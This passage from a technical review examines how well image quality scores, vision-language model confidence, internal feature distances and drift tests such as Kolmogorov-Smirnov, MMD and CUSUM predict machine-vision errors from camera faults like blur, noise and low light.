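| ResNet-18 | models' responses | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ViT-small | models' responses | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RA-MIQA | models' responses | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

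RA-MIQA, the new method, adds a second, fixed network to ViT-small to help with damage that varies across the image. But most of the improvement over MANIQA comes from the training data, since even the small ResNet-18 does much better than MANIQA on all three tasks. Comparing the image with a clean copy, as DISTS does, helped less than training on the right target.

Damage to the background was hardest to assess. For classification, RA-MIQA's rank correlation was 0.74 when the damage was uniform and 0.62 when it was worse in the background. MANIQA's fell from 0.41 to 0.23. A full-reference measure can give a high score when the main object is heavily damaged but the background is nearly clean. In one such example, the structural similarity was 0.811, but the models' composite score was only 0.046.

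RA-MIQA doesn't transfer well between different kinds of task. A version trained for classification had a rank correlation of only 0.54 on detection, and a version trained for detection had 0.46 on classification. The detection version reached 0.81 on outlining, which is more like detection. Yuan, Ikusan and colleagues tried to cover all three tasks in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment for Intelligent Sensing Applications* (2024), using a classifier based on simple features such as edges, contrast and estimated object size. They report better predictions than BRISQUE and NIQE, but they too used artificial distortions, and they tested only one model per task.

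The main weakness of the MIQD-2.5M test is that the same ten distortions appear in both the training and test images. Wang and colleagues kept all versions of each photograph in the same set, so RA-MIQA couldn't have memorised the test scenes. But it had learned what each distortion looks like and how much harm it does. HyperIQA and MANIQA had no such training, so part of the gap between them and RA-MIQA may come from its familiarity with the distortions.

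The test therefore doesn't measure how RA-MIQA would handle a new kind of damage, such as a greasy smear, water drops or a failing sensor column. Each image also has only one kind of distortion, whereas a real camera at night may produce blur and noise together, then smooth and compress the result. Software applied the distortions to finished photographs, not to raw sensor data, so they may differ from the distortions that real faults cause.

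Even among familiar distortions, mild damage was harder to assess than severe damage. Models also respond less consistently to mild damage, so the labels are harder to predict. This matters for a monitor meant to detect damage before it is obvious.

### Studies with strong correlations

Some studies find that ordinary quality scores predict performance very well. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* compared 17 measures, some of which need a reference image, on increasingly compressed images from car cameras. Several correlated above 0.7 with average precision, a standard object detection score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. Two full-reference measures exceeded 0.9, and BRISQUE exceeded 0.97 after retraining on compressed images.

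Medical images can show a similar pattern. *The object detection method aids in image reconstruction evaluation and clinical interpretation* (2024) added either a constant value or random noise to knee scans and measured how well a detector found damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. Most detection measures fell as structural similarity fell, slowly while similarity was high and steeply once it was low.

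Quality scores don't always predict a model's errors well on compressed images. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) reports correlations of only 0.21 and 0.24 between standard quality measures and object detection performance by YOLOv5s on COCO images. It concludes that none of the standard measures is practical for this purpose.

The disagreement likely arises because the studies with strong correlations usually change one thing at a time, and because average precision describes a set of images rather than a single one.

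### The effect of averaging

Averaging removes differences in content that would otherwise hide the effect of quality. Suppose a quality score follows the damage perfectly, but a model's result on an image also depends on the scene. Let $v$ be the variance due to the scene divided by the variance due to the damage. If each data point is the average of $n$ different images with the same damage, the correlation between the score and the result is

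$$r_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v/n}}$$

With $v = 9$, the correlation is 0.32 for single images and 0.96 for averages of 100. Nothing about the score has changed.

Real data show the same contrast for a variant of ZSCLIP-IQA that converts CLIP's similarities into probabilities and takes the highest one. For ResNet34, this score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.96 across the 75 averages, but its AUC for single images was 0.37. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the fitted formula had the direction wrong, probably because of a problem with the fit. Reversing the direction gives an AUC of 0.63, which is still much weaker than the correlation of the averages suggests.

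The MIQD-2.5M correlations are for single images, but each label is an average over 15 to 40 models. One classifier is either right or wrong on an image, and two classifiers may fail on different images. RA-MIQA's correlation of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that it can predict one particular classifier's errors equally well.

Beniwal, Mantini and Shah (2023), in *Image Quality Assessment for Object Detection Performance in Surveillance Videos*, criticised earlier work, including their own, for correlating averages over whole videos, because frame quality can vary within a video. They tested whether removing the lowest-scoring frames removed the most errors. Removing the worst 20% of frames by a noise or blur measure removed about 28% of the missed objects, compared with the 20% expected from removing frames at random.

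Their own no-reference score eliminated about 35%. It recompresses each frame very heavily and compares the responses of an object detector's first layer before and after. As in the re-blurring measure, a smaller change indicates a worse frame. The score was poor at finding frames with false detections, and the detector's own confidence worked best for those.

### The effect of mixing distortions

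Mixing several kinds of damage can hide a real relationship between quality scores and a model's errors, because the same score can mean different things for each kind. The sharpness scores below are an invented example with equal numbers of clean, blurred and noisy images.

| Images | Sharpness score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 80% |
| Blurred | 50 | 40% |
| Noisy | 200 | 40% |

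If a low score counts as a warning, the AUC for predicting the model's errors is 0.71 on the clean and blurred images. On the clean and noisy images it is 0.29, because the noisy images score higher than the clean ones. On all three groups it is exactly 0.50, even though the score separates the groups perfectly. A rule that flags scores far from 100 in either direction has an AUC of 0.68.

The formula that Drenkow and Unberath fitted can only rise or fall steadily with the score, so it can't represent such a rule. This may partly explain why total variation did poorly, since blur lowers it and noise raises it. A score with an AUC near 0.5 in their test may therefore still contain information about errors.

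The table sorts the available studies by both factors and includes only scores that were not trained on the models' responses. All figures are correlations.

| | One kind of damage | Many kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over many images | above 0.7 for several measures of compressed car images | 0.01 to 0.43 (Drenkow and Unberath) |
| Single images | 0.21 and 0.24 for compressed COCO images | 0.25 to 0.46 (HyperIQA and MANIQA on MIQD-2.5M) |

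The comparison is only rough, because the four groups used different images, models and quality measures, and the COCO figures appear to be for single images. It still suggests that neither averaging over images nor testing a single kind of damage is enough by itself to produce a strong correlation. Drenkow and Unberath averaged over 50,000 images per point and found weak correlations, and the COCO study did not find strong ones even though it tested only compression. The strong results come from averaging over images with a single kind of damage.

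Predicting average precision across compression levels is an easy test for a quality measure, because almost any reasonable measure falls as compression increases, and so does average precision. The size of the compressed file would probably correlate with average precision just as well. A high correlation shows that the measure responds to compression, which is useful for choosing a compression setting for a fleet of cameras, but it doesn't show that the measure can find the rare frames in which the detector will miss a pedestrian.

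Mixing kinds of distortion weakens a quality score's predictions less if the score was trained on the task. For classification, RA-MIQA's rank correlation within a single kind of distortion ranged from 0.62 for contrast to 0.77 for pixelation, and it was 0.70 for all ten kinds together. RA-MIQA had learned how much each distortion harms classification, so it could give different scores to images that look equally bad.

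### Real faults on the road

Images with real faults can be used to test both factors at once, because real faults occur in combination and a driver needs a warning about the current frame. Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues (2022) collected 789 road images from iPhone videos for *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*. The faults include rain, snow, darkness, oncoming headlights, motion blur and poor focus. For some images, they spread plant oil thinly over the lens to imitate fingerprints.

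Researchers measured how well the detector YOLOv3 located and identified objects in a labelled subset of their images. They gave each image a result from 0 to 1, with more weight on larger objects. They then trained a no-reference score on 172 images to predict this result. The score uses the statistics of fine stripes in small blocks of the image, much as BRISQUE uses the statistics of normalised pixels. It gives more weight to places where objects usually appear in the training images.

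On 50 test images, the predictions were off by 0.26 on average, and only 38% were within 0.2 of the true result. Venkataramanan and colleagues used the same images to choose one training setting, so the error on new images may be larger.

The results look better when each prediction is compared with the detector's average result for that type of fault. Venkataramanan and colleagues found a median difference of 18.8% between the two. The table gives some of the averages. The predictions cover all the road images, while the detector's results cover only the labelled ones.

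| Condition | Detector's average result | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No visible fault | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Oil on the lens | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Night | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Out of focus | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Light rain | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Heavy rain | 0.06 | 0.56 |

For the 12 types of fault with both figures, the rank correlation of these averages is about 0.67. The score fails worst on heavy rain, where the detector found almost nothing but the score predicted a better result than at night or with poor focus. Rain adds streaks and drops whose edges may resemble the detail of a good image. The score was also trained on only ten images with heavy rain.

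Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that averages are the fairer test because accuracy is a property of a set of images, and the result for one image depends on where the objects are and how far away they are. This is reasonable for checking whether a camera has performed worse this week than last. But the error on single images matters more for a car, which must decide whether to rely on the frame it has just received.

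## What the model's own outputs reveal about a bad input

Unlike a general quality score, a model's outputs depend on the model and its task. In Drenkow and Unberath's tests, the highest probability a classifier gave any class predicted its errors much better than the general quality scores did. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a threshold on this probability that flags 10% of the right answers would catch about half of the wrong ones, while the best general score would catch less than a fifth.

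An operator who only wants to predict a classifier's errors may be able to use the classifier's output probability instead of an image measure. However, a low probability doesn't show whether the camera is at fault, because a sharp photograph of an unusual bird can also produce one.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are harder to monitor because they have no fixed list of answers. An operator can check the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, prompt it to rate its confidence, or compare its internal features for the image with those for normal images.

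### Output probability

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives a confidence for the whole answer. For example, a model given a blurred photo of a dessert might write "chocolate cake", with a probability of 0.5 for "chocolate" and 0.98 for "cake" once "chocolate" is written. The average is 0.74, which hides the model's uncertainty about the dessert. A longer answer would hide it even more, because more easily predicted words would raise the average.

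Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, computed a similar average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model compressed to save memory. On 2,000 questions about clean everyday photographs, its average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all the wrong answers.

Erol concludes that this confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Erol compares average confidence with accuracy and doesn't test whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. If right answers typically scored 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, a threshold between those scores would separate them well.

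Such a threshold would probably not suit another model or task. When a much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, wrote captions, its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, yet 92.2% of the captions counted as right under a lenient rule that required only one matching word. Erol also blurred 100 images that both models had answered correctly. The blur was mild and each model got only three wrong, so the 0.999 figure is a finding about clean images.

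Object detectors output a confidence score for each box they draw, and driving studies use these scores as a baseline. But an object the detector misses has no box and therefore no score.

### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but an operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested this on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced by newer models. They added noise, defocus or JPEG compression at five severities to small sets of images and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

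On the easier questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage grew, but stated confidence stayed fairly stable and was always higher than accuracy. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe, which is a useful warning. GPT-4V refused to answer on blurred images far more often than the other two models, and its stated confidence was also the closest to its accuracy. But refusals can have other causes. Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds, probably because it misclassified distorted images as explicit.

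Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with average token probability on the same answers, using 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and six kinds of damage at three severities. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-2B, where AUC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

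| Condition | Accuracy | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks much better in most rows, but these rows contain very few errors. The model got only one of the 100 clean images wrong (99% accuracy), so the AUC of 0.92 means only that 92% of the right answers had higher confidence than that single wrong answer. Even at 92% accuracy, there are only eight errors. Token probability likely has a real advantage, because it looks better in most conditions, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

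Severe low light is the only condition in the table with plenty of both right and wrong answers, and token probability did poorly there. Ferdous simulated it by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. One model's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points to close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its average token probability fell by less than 6 points and its average stated confidence by about 3. The other model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42% accuracy, and its token probability had an AUC of only 0.54. SmolVLM rarely stated a confidence, even when the prompt asked for one.

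Rescaling the confidence doesn't solve this. Ferdous fitted a single correction on clean images, after which confidence matched accuracy more closely in most conditions but less closely in severe low light. Such a correction also doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't raise the AUC.

A simple measure such as average brightness would have caught this failure. If the original photographs had an average brightness of 100, the darkened ones would have had about 15. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the model receives the image, in addition to using token probability.

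### Answers that survive heavy blur

A monitor might also watch for changes in the answer itself, for example by asking the same question about several frames. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* gives reason to doubt that a steady answer means the model can see well. The study tested three open models on twelve benchmarks, first with the original images and then with seven increasing levels of Gaussian blur. At the strongest level, the outlines of objects were no longer recognisable.

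| Model | Fall in accuracy at the strongest blur, points | Same answer as for the clean image at the strongest blur | Same answer at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.8 | 49.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 12.4 | 57.6% | 48.1% |

LLaVA lost the least accuracy and kept the most answers. It may cope better with blur, or it may just make less use of the image.

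A model that gives the same answer after an image is blurred may still be using the image, because blur leaves broad patches of colour that can be enough to tell a beach from a forest. Chance is a less likely explanation, since a model that guessed "yes" or "no" independently at each of the seven blur levels would match its original answer every time in less than 1% of cases.

However, a model that can't detect the object may always give the same default answer. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model that answers "no" to everything once the image is too blurred would produce similar figures if about half of the correct answers are "no".

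The unchanged answers on RePOPE were 93.3% accurate, mostly because of how they were selected. An answer that doesn't change under blur is as right or wrong as it was on the clean image, so the figure is the model's clean-image accuracy on those questions. It can't show that the model got any information from the blurred images.

A model's answer can also stay the same on an unclear image because the model falls back on what it learned from text about which answers usually go with which questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and kept answering "hay" as the blur increased, though the correct answer was "grains". Its explanation changed from describing what was supposedly in the image to stating that cows generally eat hay.

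These habits can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the image is sharp. The same paper tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and a version edited to change the number of some feature, such as an ostrich with three legs instead of two. The model counted correctly in 138 of the originals but in only 6 of the edited versions. For 131 of the 138 originals it got right, it gave the same number for the edited version.

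Benchmarks can hide this reliance on text because many questions can be answered without looking closely at the image. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the system built on GLM-5.3 still answered 41.67% of 180 questions correctly under the strongest noise. That noise did about as much harm as removing the image, so most of the correct answers probably came from the text of the questions.

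### Do models give blurred images less weight?

A rational observer who can't see well relies more on other information, and there is good evidence that models do this to some extent. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested four open models on 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage of text that supported another. For example, the image might show a blue sky and the text describe a grey one. Blurring the image moved the models towards the text's answer, and replacing words in the text at random moved them towards the image's answer.

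Barua and colleagues describe a model's preference by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Their formula is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

$\pi_0$ is the preference when the model receives only the question. The evidence $e_T$ is the change in preference when the model also receives the text, and $e_V$ is the change when it receives the image instead. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for each model and collection of questions. An ideal observer that treats the two sources as independent would set both weights to 1.

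Suppose both weights are 1, $\pi_0$ is 0, the text contributes 3 and a clear image contributes −4. The sum is −1, which gives the text's answer a probability of 27%. If blur weakens the image's contribution to −1 while its weight stays at 1, the sum becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%.

The formula's weights were fitted on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used to predict cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preference for three of the models and 69% for the fourth. The same weights worked almost as well when the image was partly blacked out instead of blurred.

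The same formula helps explain the unchanged answers in the blur test, where there was no accompanying text. If blur reduces $e_V$ to zero, only the model's language prior, $\pi_0$, is left, and the answer stays the same whenever that prior already favoured it. Keeping the answer can be rational if confidence falls. With $\pi_0 = 1$ and an image that contributes 3, the preferred answer has a probability of 98%. Without the image's contribution, the probability should drop to 73%, which a monitor could detect.

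But the formula doesn't test whether the evidence falls as much as it should. It takes $e_V$ from the model's own preference, so if a model misreads a blurred image and strongly prefers the wrong answer, the formula counts that preference as strong evidence. The results are therefore compatible with the high confidence that Ferdous found in severe low light. Barua and colleagues don't claim that the models behave optimally.

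*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) estimated similar weights for four other open models. None gave both the image and the text the ideal weight of 1. Image weights ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 and text weights from 0.61 to 0.78. Two models gave the text more weight than the image, one gave it much less, and one weighted the two almost equally.

A simple check is to answer each question twice, with and without the accompanying document, and look for disagreement. In tests where the document was correct and the image heavily blurred, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time with both sources. Switching to the image-only answer whenever the two answers disagreed lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 percentage points. Keeping whichever answer had the higher probability lowered it by only 3 to 9 points. The probabilities therefore usually favoured the right source here, although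 this is an easy case because the document states the answer.

This check isn't always possible with the most capable hosted models. Basavaraj and Chandel also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 questions, but its interface gave no token probabilities. They tested it only with documents that contradicted the image, which lowered its accuracy from 96.8% to 60.2%, and did not test it with blurred images.

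### Distance between internal features

Between the image and the answer, a model converts the image into lists of numbers called features. An operator who can read them can collect the features of many normal images and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features $z$ of a new image lie from the normal ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu)}$$

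Suppose two independent features have means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A new image with values of 6 and 2.5 is one standard deviation away on the first feature and five on the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{1 + 25}$, or 5.1. The monitor raises an alarm if this distance is larger than the distances of nearly all normal images.

NIQE is similar but uses features chosen to describe natural photographs. The model's own features should be more relevant to its errors, because it computes its answer from them. They also don't require a list of known faults, so they may reveal an unexpected fault, such as a failing sensor column. But a clean image of an unfamiliar scene can be just as far from normal as a degraded one, so this method also fails to separate a quality shift from a content shift.

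Whether a monitor detects a bad input can depend on which layer it reads. In one of Dodge and Karam's networks, blur showed mainly in a late layer, so a monitor that read only the first layer would probably have missed it.

The monitor should also compare an image's features with each class separately, rather than with the average of all images. Erol cites work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, in which damage made the features of different images more alike, both within and between classes. Suppose one feature averages −3 for cats and 3 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If blur moves every image towards 0, a cat image that reaches 0 matches the overall mean exactly, even though it is three standard deviations from the nearest class. Comparing by class is harder for a model that answers open questions and has no fixed classes.

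Erol also cites a finding by Ramos and colleagues that visual features systematically record how an image was taken and processed. This finding supports the idea behind the method, but neither finding shows how many of a model's errors a distance threshold would catch when a camera is failing.

### Asking whether the image is blurred

The most direct approach is to ask the model about the image's quality. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 13,500 distorted images. For each image, the model chose from four options, each naming a type of distortion and a severity from 1 to 5. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, chose correctly 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 images, and their majority vote reached 65.7%.

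The models did best on Gaussian blur, averaging 67%, and worst on the traces left by denoising, where they scored below 27%, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model in the test, scored 38.4% at the mildest severity and 72.9% at the strongest. A monitor built on it would therefore be least reliable when damage is mild. Letting models reason at length before answering lowered the score in four of five comparisons.

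The test has two weaknesses as a guide to monitoring. Every image was distorted, so the results don't show how often a model would report blur in a clean one. A model could also often find the answer from the options, without looking at the image. In an example from the paper, the options are Gaussian blur at level 1, lens blur at level 3, Gaussian blur at level 3 (the correct answer) and JPEG compression at level 5. Only the correct answer shares its type with one alternative and its level with another, and Goyal and colleagues built all the questions by the same rule. The modest scores suggest that few models used this pattern, but some scores may be too high.

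A model can give poor answers even when it has information about the damage. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that details relevant to quality were lost where visual features are connected to language. Training the image encoder to match its features more closely to words raised accuracy in naming distortions from 14.92% to 84.43%. An operator could train a model to report faults in this way, though the gain might not extend to faults missing from the training images. *SenseBench* (2026) reports that the ability to identify damage in satellite pictures also varies between blur, cloud, compression and noise.

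For a model in use, whether an image is good enough for the task often matters more than whether it is damaged. *CLEAR* (2026) prompts a model to identify any damage, decide whether it can still answer confidently, and restore the image only if it can't. This could avoid many needless alarms, but it relies on the model's judgement of what it can see. That judgement can fail, as in the sheep example, where a model that misses the ear tag gets no sign that anything is missing.

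### Using these signals with an image measure

Image measures can raise an alarm over damage that does a model little harm. When Jawaid and colleagues tested models on drawn geometry and physics scenes, noise with a standard deviation of 40 lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 50.8% to 49.8%, and Grok 4.6's from 52.7% to 50.4%. That much noise would set off almost any alarm based on an accurate noise estimate, but a useful signal from the model's outputs would not raise one, because the answers had hardly become worse.

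The opposite happened in severe low light, where the image was obviously bad but the models' confidence barely changed. The table shows how an operator can interpret the combinations.

| | Model's confidence is normal | Model's confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Image score is normal** | No warning, but the answer may rest on language habits | The content is probably difficult, so cleaning the lens is unlikely to help |
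| **Image score is poor** | The damage is harmless, or the model is failing silently | The damage is probably causing errors |

A poor image with normal confidence is the hardest combination to interpret, because Jawaid's noisy drawings and Ferdous's dark photographs could both produce it. A large feature distance wouldn't show whether the answer is wrong, since features can change without changing the answer. Asking the model about the image might identify the fault, but wouldn't show whether the answer is wrong either. The operator has to test the model beforehand on labelled images with the same kind of damage and, if accuracy falls, reject inputs with that damage however confident the model is.

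## Turning scores into alarms when the data shift

A quality gate rejects or reroutes any input whose quality score is below a threshold. If a gate wrongly flags 1% of good frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second, it raises 18 false flags a minute, or nearly 26,000 a day. To raise only one a day, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one good frame in 2.6 million, and a single stop in front of a blank wall would produce more false flags than that.

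Waiting for several low-scoring frames in a row doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If frames were independent, five false flags in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion, but a wall that sets off one flag usually sets off the next four as well.

A monitor has to pool scores over time and compare them with the same camera's normal scores. The operator stores the scores from a chosen reference period, compares new scores with them, raises an alarm if they differ too much, and then looks for the cause.

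### The reference period

Like the baselines described earlier, the reference has to come from a camera known to be working, for example in the first two weeks after a technician cleaned the lens and checked the focus. The monitor should also record the conditions for each score, such as the time, place, exposure and sensitivity setting, because a sharpness score of 60 may be normal at night but indicate a problem at noon.

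Storing the whole distribution of scores is better than storing only the average. If water drops ruin one frame in twenty, the average hardly moves, but the number of very low scores rises sharply.

Splitting the reference data by condition soon leaves few readings in each group. Four light levels, three kinds of weather and ten stretches of road make 120 groups, so 10,000 readings average about 83 per group. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a test that compares new and reference data given their recorded context, and only for contexts that occur in the new data. With this test, a week of night driving would count as unusual only if it differed from the night driving in the reference data.

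### Comparing two sets of scores

A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference between two sets of readings would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the share of readings at or below each possible score, $F_p(z)$ in the reference and $F_q(z)$ in the new data, and takes the largest gap:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

If 10% of the reference readings and 35% of this week's are at or below 60, the gap at that score is 0.25. With 100 independent readings in each set, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce one that large in one check out of 20. With 1,000 readings in each set the limit is about 0.06, and with a million it is 0.002. A very large sample can therefore make a trivial difference significant, so the operator should also look at the size of the gap.

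The test handles one score at a time. If a monitor tests 20 independent scores at the 5% level, at least one gives a false alarm in 64% of checks. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of scores, here to 0.25%, which reduces the chance of any false alarm in a check to at most 5%. But a monitor that repeats the whole check every hour would still raise about one false alarm a day.

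*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of continuous monitoring and found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect. It also tested the population stability index, which compares the share of readings in each score range. The index often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 readings.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares several scores, or a model's internal features, at once. It needs a similarity function $\kappa$, which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In terms of average similarity,

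$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}(\text{ref}, \text{ref}) + \overline{\kappa}(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{ref}, \text{new})$$

If readings have an average similarity of 0.6 within each set but only 0.4 across the two, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the sets came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero. To check whether the result is unusually large, the software shuffles all the readings into two random groups, recalculates, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result of at least 0.4. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares different libraries' versions of the same test, because implementation details can affect both detection and speed.

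### What these tests detect

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports one of the first broad comparisons of such tests on images. The comparison used two collections of very small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, and changed the test sets by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a class. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of a classifier's output probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected Gaussian noise, averaged over cases in which 10%, half or all of the images were noisy.

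| Standard deviation of the noise | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| 100 | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |

Rabanser and colleagues found that only the strongest noise was easy to detect. They did not test blur. Changes affecting only 10% of the images were hard to detect, and they suggested that checking images one by one might work better for such changes.

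Some of the detected changes were harmless. When the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, the test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently.

Later work on medical images casts doubt on using output probabilities to detect camera faults. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, changed the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms. With 250 examinations, the test on outputs detected 25% of these changes. MMD tests on image features detected at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. The test on outputs was better at detecting changes in how common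 a disease was, which makes sense because a classifier's outputs should depend on the disease and not on the scanner.

In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test combined with a second classifier detected a switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines. The p-value was below 0.001 after the switch, compared with 0.41 without one. The model's accuracy also fell after the switch.

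The largest test on real hospital data shows that these methods can need thousands of images. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on image features and model outputs detected the change, with a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed almost the same. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of male patients. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, and with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could need months to collect that many X-rays.

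Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether an alarm means that a model is doing worse. They applied 30 kinds and strengths of change, including blur and noise, to chest X-rays and compared 200 changed images with 200 reference images each time. Across two classifiers, a test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. With clean images, each test gave one or two false alarms in 30 checks.

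They then altered the features in a way that could not change any of the classifier's outputs. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did. The feature test correctly detected a change, but that change could not have caused any errors. Both classifiers were less accurate than the study's plan required, though two more accurate classifiers gave the same result in a follow-up.

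### Adding up small drops

The tests above need a whole batch of readings before they give an answer. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, updates after every reading. If the reference scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then a new score $x_t$ has a standardised drop of $z_t = (\mu - x_t)/\sigma$, and

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero while the camera is healthy. With $k = 0.5$ and a sum that starts at 0, drops of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.3 give successive sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.5.

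If the lens drifts out of focus and the scores fall by one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 per frame on average and reaches 5 after about ten frames. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives exact averages for $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ and compares them with a rule that flags any single reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Both methods detect changes in either direction.

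| Change in the mean, standard deviations | Readings until alarm, single-reading rule | Readings until alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small changes much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. Many operators run both rules, which would suit a camera that can lose focus gradually or suddenly get mud on its lens.

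These settings come from factories, where readings may be minutes or hours apart. At 30 frames a second, they would produce false alarms constantly. For a rule that watches only for drops, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of readings between false alarms:

$$\mathrm{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, false alarms occur on average about every 940 readings, or 31 seconds of video. The interval between them grows exponentially with $h$, while the detection delay grows only linearly. Raising $h$ to 12.9 reduces false alarms to one a day, and the rule still detects a drop of one standard deviation in about 26 frames. Both figures assume independent readings that follow a bell curve.

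CUSUM also helps date a fault. The change probably began just after the sum was last at zero, and the operator can compare that time with a log of repairs and software updates. After a repair, the operator can restart the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero, so that the alarm returns sooner if the repair didn't work. This cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation drop from 10.4 readings to 6.35.

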